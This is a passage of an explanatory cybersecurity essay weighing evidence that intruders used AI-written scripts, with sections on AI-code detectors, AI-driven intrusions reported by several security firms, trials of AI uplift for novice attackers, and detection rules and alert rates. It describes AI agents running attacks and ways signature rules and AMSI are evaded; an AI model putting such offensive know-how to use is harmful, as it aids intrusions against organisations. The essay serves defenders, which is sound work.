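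Detectors score far lower on unfamiliar code. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) collected two million code samples written by people and 77 models in nine programming languages. They trained detectors on solutions to programming puzzles in three languages, then tested them on other languages and other kinds of code, such as research software and general-purpose programs.

| Test material | Average macro-F1 |
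|---|---|
| Familiar kind of code, familiar language | 0.63 |
| Familiar kind of code, new language | 0.42 |
| New kind of code, familiar language | 0.20 |
| New kind of code, new language | 0.21 |

Random guessing scored 0.46 on the full test, and every detector the researchers trained scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, scored 0.62 on a sample of the data when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. That score is still too low to support an accusation that someone used AI to write a script.

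An intruder's PowerShell script would be new to these detectors in both respects, as PowerShell is not among the nine languages. *MultiAIGCD* (2025) found that detectors do worse on languages missing from their training data, with a sharp drop for Go. Detectors made for ordinary prose also have serious difficulty with code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven of them and attributes the difficulty to code's different grammar and meaning.

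Detectors also tend to mistake human code for AI code rather than the reverse. Orel and colleagues found human-written samples that every detector took for AI, but no AI-written samples that every detector missed. When they read the misjudged human code, they found that it was unlike the human code in the training data but had none of the expected causes of error, such as boilerplate, wordy comments or repetition. Attack scripts are also unusual, so a detector may flag a human-written one as AI.

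Detectors also struggle with code of mixed authorship. In a separate test, the best detector in *AICD Bench* had to sort code into four groups: human, AI, human code that a model had rewritten or completed, and AI code made to look human. It labelled 78.1% of the AI code as AI, but also 58.1% of the reworked human code and 7.4% of the purely human code. The ratio used in the Bayesian example is therefore about 10.6 when an "AI" verdict is used to distinguish AI code from purely human code, but only about 1.3 when it is used to distinguish AI code from reworked human code. An investigator could not use the verdict to determine whether the June intruder asked a chatbot for a new script or for repairs to an old one. *Droid* (2025), an earlier collection that *AICD Bench* builds on, found most detectors almost unusable on AI code deliberately made to look human.

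Results are better when code is already known to be AI-generated and the question is which model wrote it. Tihanyi, Cherif and Dubniczky (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, collected 50,000 programs from 20 models and trained a classifier to identify the source. It was right 95.8% of the time with five candidates, 94.6% with ten and 88.5% with twenty. It still worked after the researchers had removed the comments and heavily transformed the code, so it doesn't rely only on surface features. But the classifier always picks a model from a fixed list, even if a human or an unlisted model wrote the code. When Orel and colleagues tested detectors on assigning code to one of eleven model families or to a human, the average macro-F1 was 0.15 for models included in the training data and 0.05 for new ones.

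### What stronger evidence looks like

Mistakes about the outside world can be better evidence of AI authorship than style. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026), written for the security firm Sysdig, describes a break-in on 28 November 2025 at a company's account with AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The intruder gained administrator rights in under ten minutes. The intruder also tried to take over administrator roles in the victim's other accounts and in three accounts that did not belong to the victim. One of those three may be a real account belonging to someone else, but the numbers of the other two, 123456789012 and 210987654321, are runs of consecutive digits.

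Brucato and Clark considered this behaviour consistent with hallucination, in which a model generates plausible but invented details. A person could have copied the first of those numbers from Amazon's documentation, which uses it as an example. The second is the first written backwards, which is harder to explain as copying, though a person could have typed it as a dummy value.

One of the intruder's scripts also contained an instruction to download training code from a nonexistent GitHub repository under the name of the AI company Anthropic. A model can make up an address that looks right, whereas one copied from a tutorial would normally have worked at some point. The nonexistent address is better evidence of AI authorship than the leftover server name in the June script, since people often write example server names but have little reason to invent a download address.

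The intruder in the Sysdig case also named one session "claude-session", but people can name a session anything, and the name could refer to the Claude models this intruder was running through the victim's account. Brucato and Clark thought one script's comments, its thorough error handling and how quickly the intruder produced it strongly suggested AI. The comments and error handling are signs of style, like those Huntress cited. Speed is a different kind of evidence, because the intruder had to adapt the code to the victim's account in those few minutes. The June script needed no such adaptation, so the intruder in that case could have prepared it weeks earlier.

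A record of commands can contain similar clues. *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* describes a change from mistyped commands to long, error-free scripts. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour and leaked "intent IDs". If the attacking software generated those IDs for its own use, a person would have had no reason to type them.

The best evidence would come from the operator's own computer, and Huntress once had access to an attacker's machine. *How an Attacker's Blunder Gave Us a Rare Look*, published by Huntress in September 2025, describes an attacker who clicked on a Huntress advertisement while looking into security products, started a trial and installed the company's monitoring software. The machine had the same unusual name as one that Huntress had tracked in earlier incidents. Its browser history covered about six weeks of work, often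 12 to 14 hours a day.

The history showed that the attacker signed up for Make.com, a service for automating tasks, and built a workflow there over the following month. It also contained searches for "free ai no signup" and "csv generator ai", and visits to an AI writing assistant and two AI tools for generating data. These records showed the use of AI directly, so no one had to infer it from the style of a phishing message. But Huntress suspected that several attackers shared the machine, so the history may not belong to one person.

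Even this record is evidence only that an attacker used AI tools, not that an AI wrote their malware. On the last day, while struggling to run a program for abusing Microsoft login tokens, the attacker downloaded a ready-made script from a well-known security researcher's blog and tried it against a victim.

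## Judging what the AI added to the attack

Even if an AI wrote the June script, the operator may have gained little from using AI. The AI's contribution is the difference between what happened and what the same operator could have done without it. Comparing the attack with one by an intruder who had no map of Active Directory would credit the AI with work that free tools have done for years.

SharpHound, which collects the data for BloodHound, would probably have served the June intruder better than the AI's script. It gathers permissions as well as names, and BloodHound uses this data to work out how an ordinary account could gain administrator rights. At the architects' practice, BloodHound might show that the bookkeeper's account can reset the technician's password. The June script would give the thief lists of the forty users and their groups, and the thief would have to look for such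 a connection in them.

An intruder could also have typed a few commands instead of bringing in a tool, as the intruders in Kroll's 2023 case did. So the attacker did not need AI to produce the listing, but it could still have saved time, made up for a lack of skill or produced a file that no scanner would recognize.

### Speed

The intruder ran the script within minutes of logging in, but could have run SharpHound just as soon. If the AI saved time, it probably did so while the intruder was preparing, which the victim's logs would not show. Using AI may have saved a day compared with writing the script by hand, but it probably took longer than downloading SharpHound, since the words "FULLY FIXED" suggest that at least one version failed.

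The script did not clearly speed up the theft either, since the first stolen files seem to have come from the server the intruder was already on.

Huntress nevertheless writes that adding AI to old methods lets attackers run damaging campaigns "faster than ever", but it gives no times for similar intrusions without AI. *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an essay by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, cites the security firm CrowdStrike's measurements of how long criminals take to get from a first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. The average was 29 minutes in 2025. It was already falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and according to the essay there is little evidence that AI explains the decline since then. The June intruder took half an hour to deploy s5cmd, which is a different measurement but isn't remarkably fast by comparison.

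### Skill

The public record gives mixed evidence of the June operator's skill. The operator left an example server name in the code and apparently kept the editor's default file name, but also arrived with a working password and s5cmd, and set SharpShares to skip the administrative shares. Someone who knows to use that filter could probably have run SharpHound too.

The operator may well have been unable to write the script, but that matters only if they would also have failed to find and run a free tool, and nothing public suggests they would have. The quality of the tools also isn't a good guide to the person using them. After analysing 832 accounts it had banned for misuse, Anthropic concluded that the old ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones have become less effective.

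### A file that no scanner knows

The AI most plausibly helped the attacker by producing a new file, which signature detection would not recognize. On a server with no other protection, the June script would have run where SharpHound would have been blocked.

It is unclear whether this made a difference in June. Huntress does not say which security product the server had, or whether any product examined the script. The intruder later ran SharpShares, which Huntress calls a known enumeration tool, and Huntress does not report that anything blocked it. If the server's defences allowed SharpShares to run, the intruder may not have needed an unknown tool.

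Criminals could also obtain unfamiliar files before chatbots existed. MalwareTech lists "crypter" and "polymorphism" services among those sold on the criminal market. A crypter wraps a known program so that scanners no longer recognise it, and polymorphism gives every copy different contents. MalwareTech argues that buying these services is cheaper and more effective than building a substitute with AI. This argument is more convincing for a ransomware gang with regular suppliers than for a beginner who needs a single script, because a chatbot costs the beginner almost nothing and requires no criminal contacts.

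### Huntress's two statements

Huntress wrote both that AI "isn't changing the game" in this incident and that vibe coding "lowers the barrier to entry for cybercrime". Both can be true, because the first claim is about the method used in one intrusion and the second is about how many people can use that method.

Suppose ten people each hold a stolen password for a different company like the practice, and three of them know how to list a directory. With a chatbot, eight can do it. An investigator who studied any one of the eight break-ins would find the same routine as before, but intruders would have mapped the directories of five more companies. But if the five extra people could have followed a SharpHound tutorial instead, the chatbot added no intruders.

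The June case supports the statement about the game, since the intruder followed a familiar sequence of steps. It gives hardly any support to the statement about the barrier, because nobody outside the case knows how skilled the intruder was.

Huntress's descriptions of the tooling are hard to reconcile. In its analysis, Huntress calls the June script "highly aggressive, noisy" and says there was no attempt to hide its functions. In its conclusion, it says that vibe coding lets unsophisticated attackers produce "highly capable, evasive tooling". A script can evade signature detection and still be noisy to anyone watching what it does, but "evasive" usually describes a tool designed to avoid notice. "Unfamiliar" would have been more accurate, since the June script put its results in a plainly named folder at the top of the C drive and PowerShell logged its full text.

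### An attack that stalled and then recovered

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from another intrusion. *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*, published by the security firm Symantec on 12 November 2026, describes attackers who got into the retailer's web server in September and at first made no progress.

| | Hand-typed phase, 21–22 September | Scripted phase, 23 September |
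|---|---|---|
| Commands | 110 distinct actions | About 50 long scripts in roughly two hours |
| Length | Average of about 45 characters | Median above 500 characters |
| Typing errors | Three, each corrected within seconds | None |
| Outcome | Security software stopped every payload | The attackers ran commands on a second server |

During the hand-typed phase, the attackers ran the same blocked program five times in about 20 minutes without changing their approach. The next day they sent scripts that combined several checks, labelled each result and limited the amount of output. About 10 minutes after they began querying the retailer's network-monitoring software, they had used a component that came with it to run commands on another server. Symantec found none of the techniques new. The change was in how quickly the attackers found a complicated way around the obstacle and how reliably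 they carried it out.

The lack of typing errors shows that the attackers pasted the scripts or sent them by some other automatic means. In the first phase, they made three errors in about 4,950 characters (110 × 45), or one in 1,650. At least half of the 50 scripts had 500 characters or more, so together they contained at least 12,500. Typing them by hand at the earlier error rate would have produced seven or eight errors. But people also paste scripts that they or others wrote long before, so the lack of errors does not show that an AI wrote these.

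The comments in the code are better evidence of AI. Several scripts opened with comments that stated a hypothesis, referred to earlier results and revised a previous conclusion. One comment explained that some negative results about a server had come through an unreliable channel, so the attackers needed to repeat the measurements from a machine with a direct route. A script prepared in advance could not contain notes on what had just happened in this network, and human intruders rarely write down their reasoning in a command they will use once.

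Symantec has high confidence that the attackers used AI, but only moderate confidence that a person was passing the output to an AI tool and pasting back the next command. It bases the second judgement on timing. The gap between scripts never fell below seven seconds, and pauses of two to eight minutes came before changes of strategy. Symantec could not identify the model.

None of this shows how much of the recovery was due to AI. A more skilled colleague could have taken over during the night. That would explain the better ideas, but not the comments, unless the colleague was also using a model. In that case, nothing in the logs separates the person's contribution from the model's. The attackers also had a day to learn about the web server, and the monitoring software may have been an easier route that they had not yet tried.

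The dates are a bigger problem for the comparison. Similar labelled scripts had appeared on three database servers in the same network on 18 September, before the hand-typed phase began. The comments were absent from the data for 19 to 22 September and then returned in a different style, which Symantec thinks may mean that the attackers used more than one model. The attackers apparently weren't using AI during the hand-typed phase, but they had probably used it in the same network days earlier, so that phase doesn't show what they could have achieved had they never had it.

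These attackers, or others who shared their tools, could also carry out intrusions without AI. Symantec found overlaps in files and infrastructure between this attack and intrusions at two other organisations in July and August, neither of which showed signs of AI.

Even so, the retailer case is better evidence than the June case that AI made a real contribution. The comments show a model, or someone relying on one, diagnosing a failure in a particular network and correcting an earlier mistake, which SharpHound can't do. Huntress describes no obstacle in the victim's network that the June intruder needed AI to overcome.

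A similar contrast between fast and slow work appears in an attack on a British school by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's November 2026 analysis for the security firm Bitdefender, compares the gaps between commands. The attacker took two to sixteen minutes between steps when deciding what to do next, but only 40 to 101 seconds to try again after a command failed, whatever the size of the change. One complete rewrite took 47 seconds and the small edit just before it took 49, although a person writing by hand should need longer for a rewrite.

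Baciu reads this as a person choosing the tasks and a model handling the retries. Bitdefender could not confirm that, because it had no access to the attacker's machine and could not rule out that someone was copying text to and from a chatbot. If Baciu is right, the AI saved the attacker a few minutes per failed command. That adds up in a task like linking the schools' separate Active Directory domains, where most commands fail.

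### Attacks said to have taken weeks off the work

Two other companies have put a figure on the time saved. On 8 July 2026, the day Huntress published its report, the Israeli firm Sygnia described an extortion attack on an organisation's AWS systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, one attacker did in 72 hours what would otherwise have taken weeks. Using only familiar techniques, the attacker simultaneously searched for passwords and keys, created ways to get back in, copied databases and disrupted services to pressure the victim.

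ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) is more specific, saying that such an operation would normally take one person several weeks. Neither account gives a calculation or describes a comparable attack without AI, so the estimate appears to be the judgement of experienced investigators. They may be right, but readers cannot check it.

The argument is also partly circular. According to Elektrine's *Sygnia*, a short online summary, the signs that led Sygnia to suspect AI included the attack's speed, custom scripts, formatted reports and many activities running in parallel. If the speed is a reason to think the attacker used AI, it cannot also be an independent measure of what the AI contributed. Callahan (2026) reports in *The 72-Hour Breach* that the attacker used four access keys from four accounts within one second. Nobody could do that by hand,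 but a few lines of ordinary code could, with no AI involved when the code runs.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1586* (2026) is suitably cautious in saying that the attacker "apparently" used AI-assisted workflows, and it notes that Sygnia did not identify a model. The victim's weaknesses also contributed to the attack's speed. Infosecurity Magazine mentions gaps in monitoring, identity controls and incident preparation. Avi Dayan, who leads incident response at Sygnia, said that AI has "the potential to lower the barrier to entry", a more careful version of Huntress's claim.

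The evidence of AI use is stronger in Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*. Unit 42, the research and incident response team of Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ransomware attack in which AI agents used more than 50 known techniques in under 10 hours. Its investigators found parallel calls to several AI models and structured text files that passed information from one agent to another. The attacker also told them about the AI during negotiations. The files support this claim, which matters because an extortionist has reason to exaggerate their abilities.

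Unit 42 compares the attack to the work of several red teams, groups that companies hire to attack them as a test, and says people would normally need around two weeks to do it. It does not explain how it reached that figure or how many hours of work a day it assumes. Two weeks of round-the-clock work is 336 hours, more than 33 times as long as the attack. Ten eight-hour working days are 80 hours, a little over eight times as long. Red teams also take care not to damage their client's business, which slows them down in ways that do not affect criminals.

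Neither estimate is much help in judging the June case. In both of those attacks, software apparently carried out many steps at once, while the June intruder seems to have used AI for one script and done the rest by hand.

### Trials of AI help for novices

Reports of real attacks can't show whether AI lowers the barrier to entry, because nobody sees how the same people would have done without it. A trial that gives AI to only some participants can provide better evidence.

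The best-designed study is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The research institute RAND ran it for the British government's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. They attempted three simulated attacks, each from start to finish.

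Most of the gains were too small to be statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either.

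A result that is "not significant" doesn't show that the AI was useless. In a hypothetical trial, 48% of 40 novices with AI finish, compared with 30% of 40 novices without it. The difference is 18 points, but with groups that small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +39 points, so the result is compatible with no help at all and also with a great deal of help.

Aguirre and colleagues saw the strongest effect among novices on the first questions of each attack. They call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave beginners enough basic skill or motivation to get started but helped less with the rest. This matters for the June script because listing a network is an early step. A beginner who has just logged in to FILES1 and doesn't know what a domain controller is could get a usable answer from a chatbot in a minute.

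A hacking contest produced different results. In November 2025, Hack The Box, a security training company, held a 72-hour "capture the flag" contest, in which teams solve security puzzles and submit a hidden piece of text as proof. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports results for 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams. Elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. The contest is weaker evidence than the RAND trial because Mitchell doesn't mention random assignment, and the teams that entered with AI may have been different from the start.

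*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) suggests why beginners can get stuck. It examines 2,299 chat messages from 41 people who used an AI assistant during a 24-hour university contest, but has no comparison group without AI. Novices wrote vague prompts and left out details the model needed, and some kept asking for another answer in the hope that one would work. That resembles the loop Huntress inferred from the June script's title. It is a poor strategy for a hard puzzle, but it may be good enough for a directory listing, where an error message or a filled spreadsheet shows whether the script worked. Some participants with little or no knowledge of the field did better by asking the assistant to teach them, and solved problems they could not otherwise have attempted.

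Tang and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same 17 challenges without a person writing the prompts. The best one scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32 in model fees. The novices' prompts had limited the models' performance. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested several agents against ten professionals on a real university network with about 8,000 machines. The best agent beat nine of them, and systematic enumeration was one of the agents' strengths.

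RAND's follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), has made the results of its earlier trial out of date. The researchers gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung. Most participants in the trial had failed the harder challenges after up to eight hours with a chatbot.

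This is the strongest support for Huntress's claim about the barrier, but it concerns agents that run commands themselves, whereas the June intruder seems to have run the script by hand. The researchers who operated the agent were not novices, but their prompts required no expertise that a novice would lack. The target machines were also undefended, so Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders who can notice and respond to an attack.

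## Detecting a script that has never been seen before

A file hash can identify a script only after somebody has found a copy. Suppose an intruder leaves a listing script on a law firm's server, and the firm sends it to an antivirus company. The company adds the file's hash to a list of known malware, which its customers' machines download. A month later the same file arrives on FILES1 at the architects' practice. The antivirus program there calculates the file's hash, finds it on the list and blocks the file.

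If Huntress is right that the June script had never existed before, no list contained its hash on 3 June. Publishing the script in July did not help much, because the next intruder who asks a chatbot for one will get different text, and changing even the colour of one message would change the hash.

A defender who hashes the text Huntress published could also get a value that doesn't match the file the intruder ran, because the PowerShell log does not preserve a file's encoding. The security company Vectra AI points out that the hash of an original file is still useful in an investigation. If the practice's technician finds Untitled1.ps1 on FILES1, the technician can use its hash to check whether the same file is on other servers.

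### Searching for text from a published script

A string rule can still match a script after small changes, because it looks for a few distinctive phrases and ignores the rest of the file. Defenders already use such rules against ADRecon, a published PowerShell script for mapping Active Directory that the criminal group FIN7 reportedly used. Detection Wiki's *PowerShell ADRecon Execution* reproduces a public rule that searches Event ID 4104 entries for the name of ADRecon's report file or any of three of its function names.

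Anyone could write a similar rule that matches the June script's title. The rule would catch an intruder who reused the script with a new server name, and running the rule on old logs might find earlier victims. It would miss new scripts that chatbots wrote for the same purpose. A more general string, such as "AD_Report", might match some of those scripts, but it might also match reports that administrators produce for their own use.

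### Inspecting a script as it runs

In Windows, the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) lets PowerShell submit code to the installed antivirus program just before running it. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* explains why file scanning was not enough. An antivirus company writes a signature for a string in a malicious script, and the script's author splits the string in two. The company updates its scanner to rejoin split strings, and the author encodes the whole script. After a few more rounds, the scanner can no longer determine what the file does.

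But PowerShell has to decode a script before running it, and AMSI passes the decoded version to the antivirus program. This also works when an intruder types commands at a prompt and there is no file to scan.

AMSI would have helped less in June, because the script did not hide what it did. AMSI would have given the antivirus program much the same text as the file contained, and the program would still have needed a reason to classify it as malicious. Microsoft gives an example of a short script that is "too benign to detect on its own", since a signature for it would also match many harmless scripts. A signature for a script that lists users and saves them to a spreadsheet would have the same problem.

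AMSI has other gaps. In Microsoft's antivirus program, it requires script scanning to be on, and according to Microsoft it does not support Python or Perl. Intruders also try to disable it, so *Detect Anti-Malware Scan Interface (AMSI) Bypass Attempts CM0110*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends monitoring AMSI's code in memory for changes.

### Recognising the other tools

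The script was the only unfamiliar tool that Huntress named in this intrusion. SharpShares, which the intruder also used, had been public for years. ManageEngine's *Detecting the presence of SharpShares tool* (2024) describes a rule that the software company added on 20 February 2024, more than two years before the intrusion. The company's *SharpShares Detection* gives the criteria for such a rule, which raises a critical alert when a program named sharpshares.exe starts. The rule also checks the "original file name", a label inside the program that normally survives renaming. Huntress gives the intruder's file name as SharpShares.exe, so this rule should have matched if the server was recording program starts.

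The alert would have come too late to stop the first theft, because the intruder ran SharpShares after s5cmd. A rule for s5cmd would have been more useful. Huntress' earlier post *Exposing Data Exfil* describes a ransomware attack in which intruders copied documents with s5cmd. It also describes a nearly identical command in another incident five weeks before that attack.

Antivirus programs have little reason to block s5cmd because it is legitimate software, but its name can be a good warning in an organisation that doesn't use it. ransomware.live's *INC Ransom* (2026) offers a search for s5cmd or the backup program Restic running with upload options, and calls the pair "high-signal" because they are uncommon on ordinary machines. The site added that search on 23 July, seven weeks after the intrusion. Nobody at the practice has ever used s5cmd, so one simple rule matching the program's name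 would detect the start of the theft.

### Huntress's case against signatures

Huntress reasons that a chatbot can give every intruder a different script, but each script still has to query the directory. It concludes that defenders should abandon signatures and look for that behaviour.

*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues, 2026) supports the middle part of this argument with an experiment. The researchers compared real malicious scripts with versions that language models wrote from descriptions of them. They ran both on an isolated Windows machine and recorded which public detection rules each one triggered. The two versions mostly triggered the same rules, even though their text often differed a good deal. With the best model, the median overlap in triggered rules was 84.5%, and 48.4% of the AI versions triggered exactly the same rules as the originals.

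The overlap is the number of rules that both versions triggered, divided by the number that at least one triggered. If the real script triggers rules A, B, C and D and the AI version triggers A, B, C and E, they share three of the five rules, an overlap of 60%.

The result applies only loosely to the June script. The researchers had trained the models on malicious PowerShell, whereas the June intruder probably used an ordinary chatbot. Only 12 of the rules covered discovery, the category that includes listing a directory. The experiment also did not measure how often the rules would raise false alarms in a working network.

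The rules that still worked after the rewriting were themselves signatures, which weakens the conclusion that defenders should abandon signatures. They came from Sigma, a public collection of patterns for searching logs. Some describe a program starting or a file changing, and others match particular text in PowerShell's log. *VibeCoded Malware Targeting Active Directory Services*, an advisory from the security company UltraViolet Cyber, goes further than Huntress by stating that AI-written scripts "will not match any known hash or string signature". The advisory includes no test of this claim, and a new script can match an old string signature if it contains the same command.

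Attackers can evade some written rules by making small changes to a command. *You Cannot Escape Me* (Uetz, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) examined 292 Sigma rules for programs starting on Windows and found that such changes could evade 110 completely and another 19 in part, or 44% in total. An attacker can also evade a rule by accident, by phrasing a command in a way the rule's author did not foresee, and an AI-written script could easily do this.

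The main alternative is anomaly detection, which learns what is normal and reports departures from it. According to Uetz and colleagues, it often produces too many false alerts to be practical. They kept the signature rules and added a machine learning system, trained on them, to find events that resembled a rule without matching it. On four weeks of data from a network with more than 50,000 users, the system detected 70% of their evasions and raised no false alerts.

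The idea behind Huntress's preference for detecting behaviour is older than vibe coding. In 2013 David Bianco, a security specialist, proposed the "Pyramid of Pain", which ranks the things defenders can look for by how much trouble detecting them causes an attacker. Hashes are at the bottom because attackers can change them in seconds, and methods of attack are at the top. But Sqrrl, where Bianco worked, explains in *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* that hashes are easy to collect and use, while most security tools are poorly suited to detecting methods. DShield's *IOC's turning into IOOI's* calls the ranking a "Pyramid of Effort" for this reason.

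Huntress does not discuss that effort. It gives no false-alarm rate for the SIEM rules that identified the June activity, does not say how long after the script ran an alert appeared, and does not compare its SIEM with other products. Huntress ran the script on a laboratory domain, where it could have tested several antivirus programs, but it reports no such test. Its report is evidence that behavioural rules can recognise this activity, but it does not show whether they would do so early enough, with a manageable amount of work, or better than what the victim already had.

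Huntress (2026) acknowledges the noise in its July round-up, writing of its service for protecting user accounts that new customers have "no baseline yet, so everything looks anomalous", and announcing a feature that cuts alerts about unexpected logins by 40–50%. It also gives a milder version of the advice there, that defenders who look for directory enumeration and staged theft are "still on the right track", which is easier to defend than abandoning signatures. TechRadar got the advice backwards by introducing its story with a question about attacks in which "signatures and behaviors can no longer be used".

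### Behaviours to watch for

The June intrusion produced several kinds of activity that a defender could look for without having seen the script before, but all of them also occur in ordinary administration.

| Behaviour | Where it appears | Ordinary work that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| A server that rarely queries the directory requests every user, computer and group | Monitoring on the domain controller; script text under Event ID 4104 on the server | Inventory software, audits, troubleshooting |
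| Nine data files appear in a new folder | File-creation events from EDR or Sysmon | Scheduled reports, preparation for a migration |
| A ZIP archive appears beside the folder | File-creation events; program starts, if a separate program made the archive | Backups, log files packed for a supplier |
| A cloud transfer tool runs for the first time | Program starts; firewall records of the upload | A new cloud backup, moving files to a website |
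| One server contacts many others in search of shared folders | Network records; program starts for a known tool | Backup software, security scans |

Sysmon is a free Microsoft tool that adds detailed records to the Windows event log. A defender should check that these records exist before writing rules that depend on them. *Building a Detection Foundation* (Perez, 2026) describes organisations that rely entirely on EDR or antivirus software and don't know which Windows logs they have switched on.

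The first behaviour is the most useful to detect because it comes earliest. Microsoft's Defender for Identity detects it with sensors on the domain controllers, but Microsoft says some of its alerts need a learning period to establish what is normal. An alert for listing users and groups through the SAM-R protocol doesn't work for the first four weeks. Lowering the threshold makes it work immediately, but without a record of which machines normally make such queries.

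Detection with a decoy account doesn't require a learning period. The practice could create a user called "Old Scanner" that nobody uses and set an alert for any query about it. A script that requests every user will request that one too, but so will inventory software. Liongard, which sells such software, warns its customers that its broad directory query can trigger this alert and that Microsoft's SIEM can't distinguish Liongard's tool from an intruder. Microsoft gives the decoy alert a low severity.

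Other companies also report harmless activity that resembles an attack. Splunk's *AdsiSearcher Account Discovery*, a rule that detects one kind of directory search in the PowerShell log, lists troubleshooting by administrators as a known cause of false alarms. In *PowerShell Share Enumeration Script*, Elastic reminds analysts that administrators use PowerShell for automation and routine reports.

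Rules for the same behaviour can differ in what they detect. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), written for the research organisation MITRE, recommends counting the distinct ways of carrying out a technique and checking how many of them a rule can observe. When looking for a domain controller, the June script tried nltest only if DNS failed. A rule triggered by the program nltest starting would probably have missed this search, because DNS normally works on a server in the domain. A rule that searches Event ID 4104 for the word "nltest" would still have matched, because PowerShell also logs lines that never run.

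The DFIR Report's *ShareFinder* (2023) describes a tool for finding shared folders that can skip the standard administrative shares, much like the filter the June intruder used with SharpShares. A rule that looks for those shares by name would miss such a search, but one that counts how many machines a single server contacts could still detect it.

Feffer distinguishes a rule's robustness, which is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid, from its precision, which is how well it separates attacks from harmless activity. A rule that matches the title of the June script is precise, but an attacker can easily avoid it. A rule that matches bulk directory queries is more robust, because an intruder who wants a full list can hardly avoid making them. It is also less precise, because inventory programs make the same queries.

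### How many alerts a rule produces

Combining behaviours makes a rule more precise, but the rule then can't trigger an alert until the last of them occurs. The following example uses invented rates for an organisation with 1,000 servers.

Each day, 1% of the 1,000 servers make bulk directory queries, nearly always for a legitimate reason. A rule that reports every such case gives 10 alerts a day (1,000 × 0.01). In 5% of those cases, a cloud transfer tool runs soon after the queries. A rule that requires both gives 0.5 alerts a day (10 × 0.05), or one every two days.

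The June script packed its own results into an archive, so a defender could also use an intermediate rule that alerts on bulk queries followed by a new archive, without waiting for the transfer tool. If a new archive follows on 20% of the days with bulk queries, the rule gives 2 alerts a day.

| Rule | Alerts a day | Time to check them, at 15 minutes each | Earliest alert in the June intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
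| Bulk queries | 10 | 2.5 hours | While the script was running |
| Bulk queries, then an archive | 2 | 30 minutes | When the script finished |
| Bulk queries, then a transfer tool | 0.5 | 7.5 minutes on average | About half an hour after the script, when data may already have been leaving |

Suppose this network has one intrusion like the June case each year, and all three rules detect it. The first rule produces about 3,650 alerts a year and the last about 183, and only one alert from each is real. The last rule is 20 times as precise as the first, but more than 99% of its alerts are still false.

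That is the usual result when attacks are rare. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or between 2 and 13 a day, came from true attacks, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a business reason. Most organisations receive far fewer alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median at roughly 100 a day and the largest environments at nearly 1,000, but notes that there is no standard way to count them. For the median organisation, the first rule alone would add 10% to the workload.

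False alarms are less of a problem on a small network. If the practice's two servers behaved like those in the example, the first rule would produce one false alarm every 50 days. The practice should therefore use that early rule and has little reason to wait for a transfer tool to appear.

The combined rule would also miss an intruder who used an unfamiliar transfer program, moved the files from another server or waited until the next day. A large organisation could run the early rule as well, at a lower priority, so that an analyst who sees a transfer alert can find the queries that came before it.

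Another way to reduce the 10 daily alerts is to exclude known causes. If inventory software on seven servers accounts for seven of them, an exclusion leaves three, and the rule still fires early. CrowdStrike's *Caught in the Act* says that analysts using its product can exclude particular users, such as administrators who carry out routine audits. But at the practice, excluding the technician would also hide anyone who had stolen the technician's password. Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, advise building exclusions from details that an attacker would find difficult to change. An exclusion limited to the inventory program running on its own server under its own account would be safer than one covering the technician everywhere. Each exclusion needs this care because, as *The Exclusion Ratchet* observes, narrowing a rule changes it permanently, whereas dismissing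 an alert affects only that alert.

The times in the table also hold only if an alert arrives as soon as its conditions are met. In July 2021, a user asked in the Microsoft forum thread *Security principal reconnaissance (LDAP) alert* (Skipster311-1, 2021) why a warning about directory queries had come two hours after the activity. A Microsoft employee replied that some detectors delay an alert while they collect more information to rule out a false positive, and that data can also arrive late. With a two-hour delay in the June case, an alert about the script would have arrived roughly an hour and a half after the intruder deployed s5cmd.

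## Stopping such an intrusion in the time available

The June intruder relied on a working password, a desktop session on a server, the ability to run new programs there, access to Amazon's storage, and shared folders that ordinary users could read. Defenders can restrict each of these. If the restrictions fail, defenders still have about half an hour to respond between the script and the transfer tool. Huntress does not say which restrictions the victim had, so any account of how each would have affected this intrusion is an inference.

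### How intruders use stolen VPN logins

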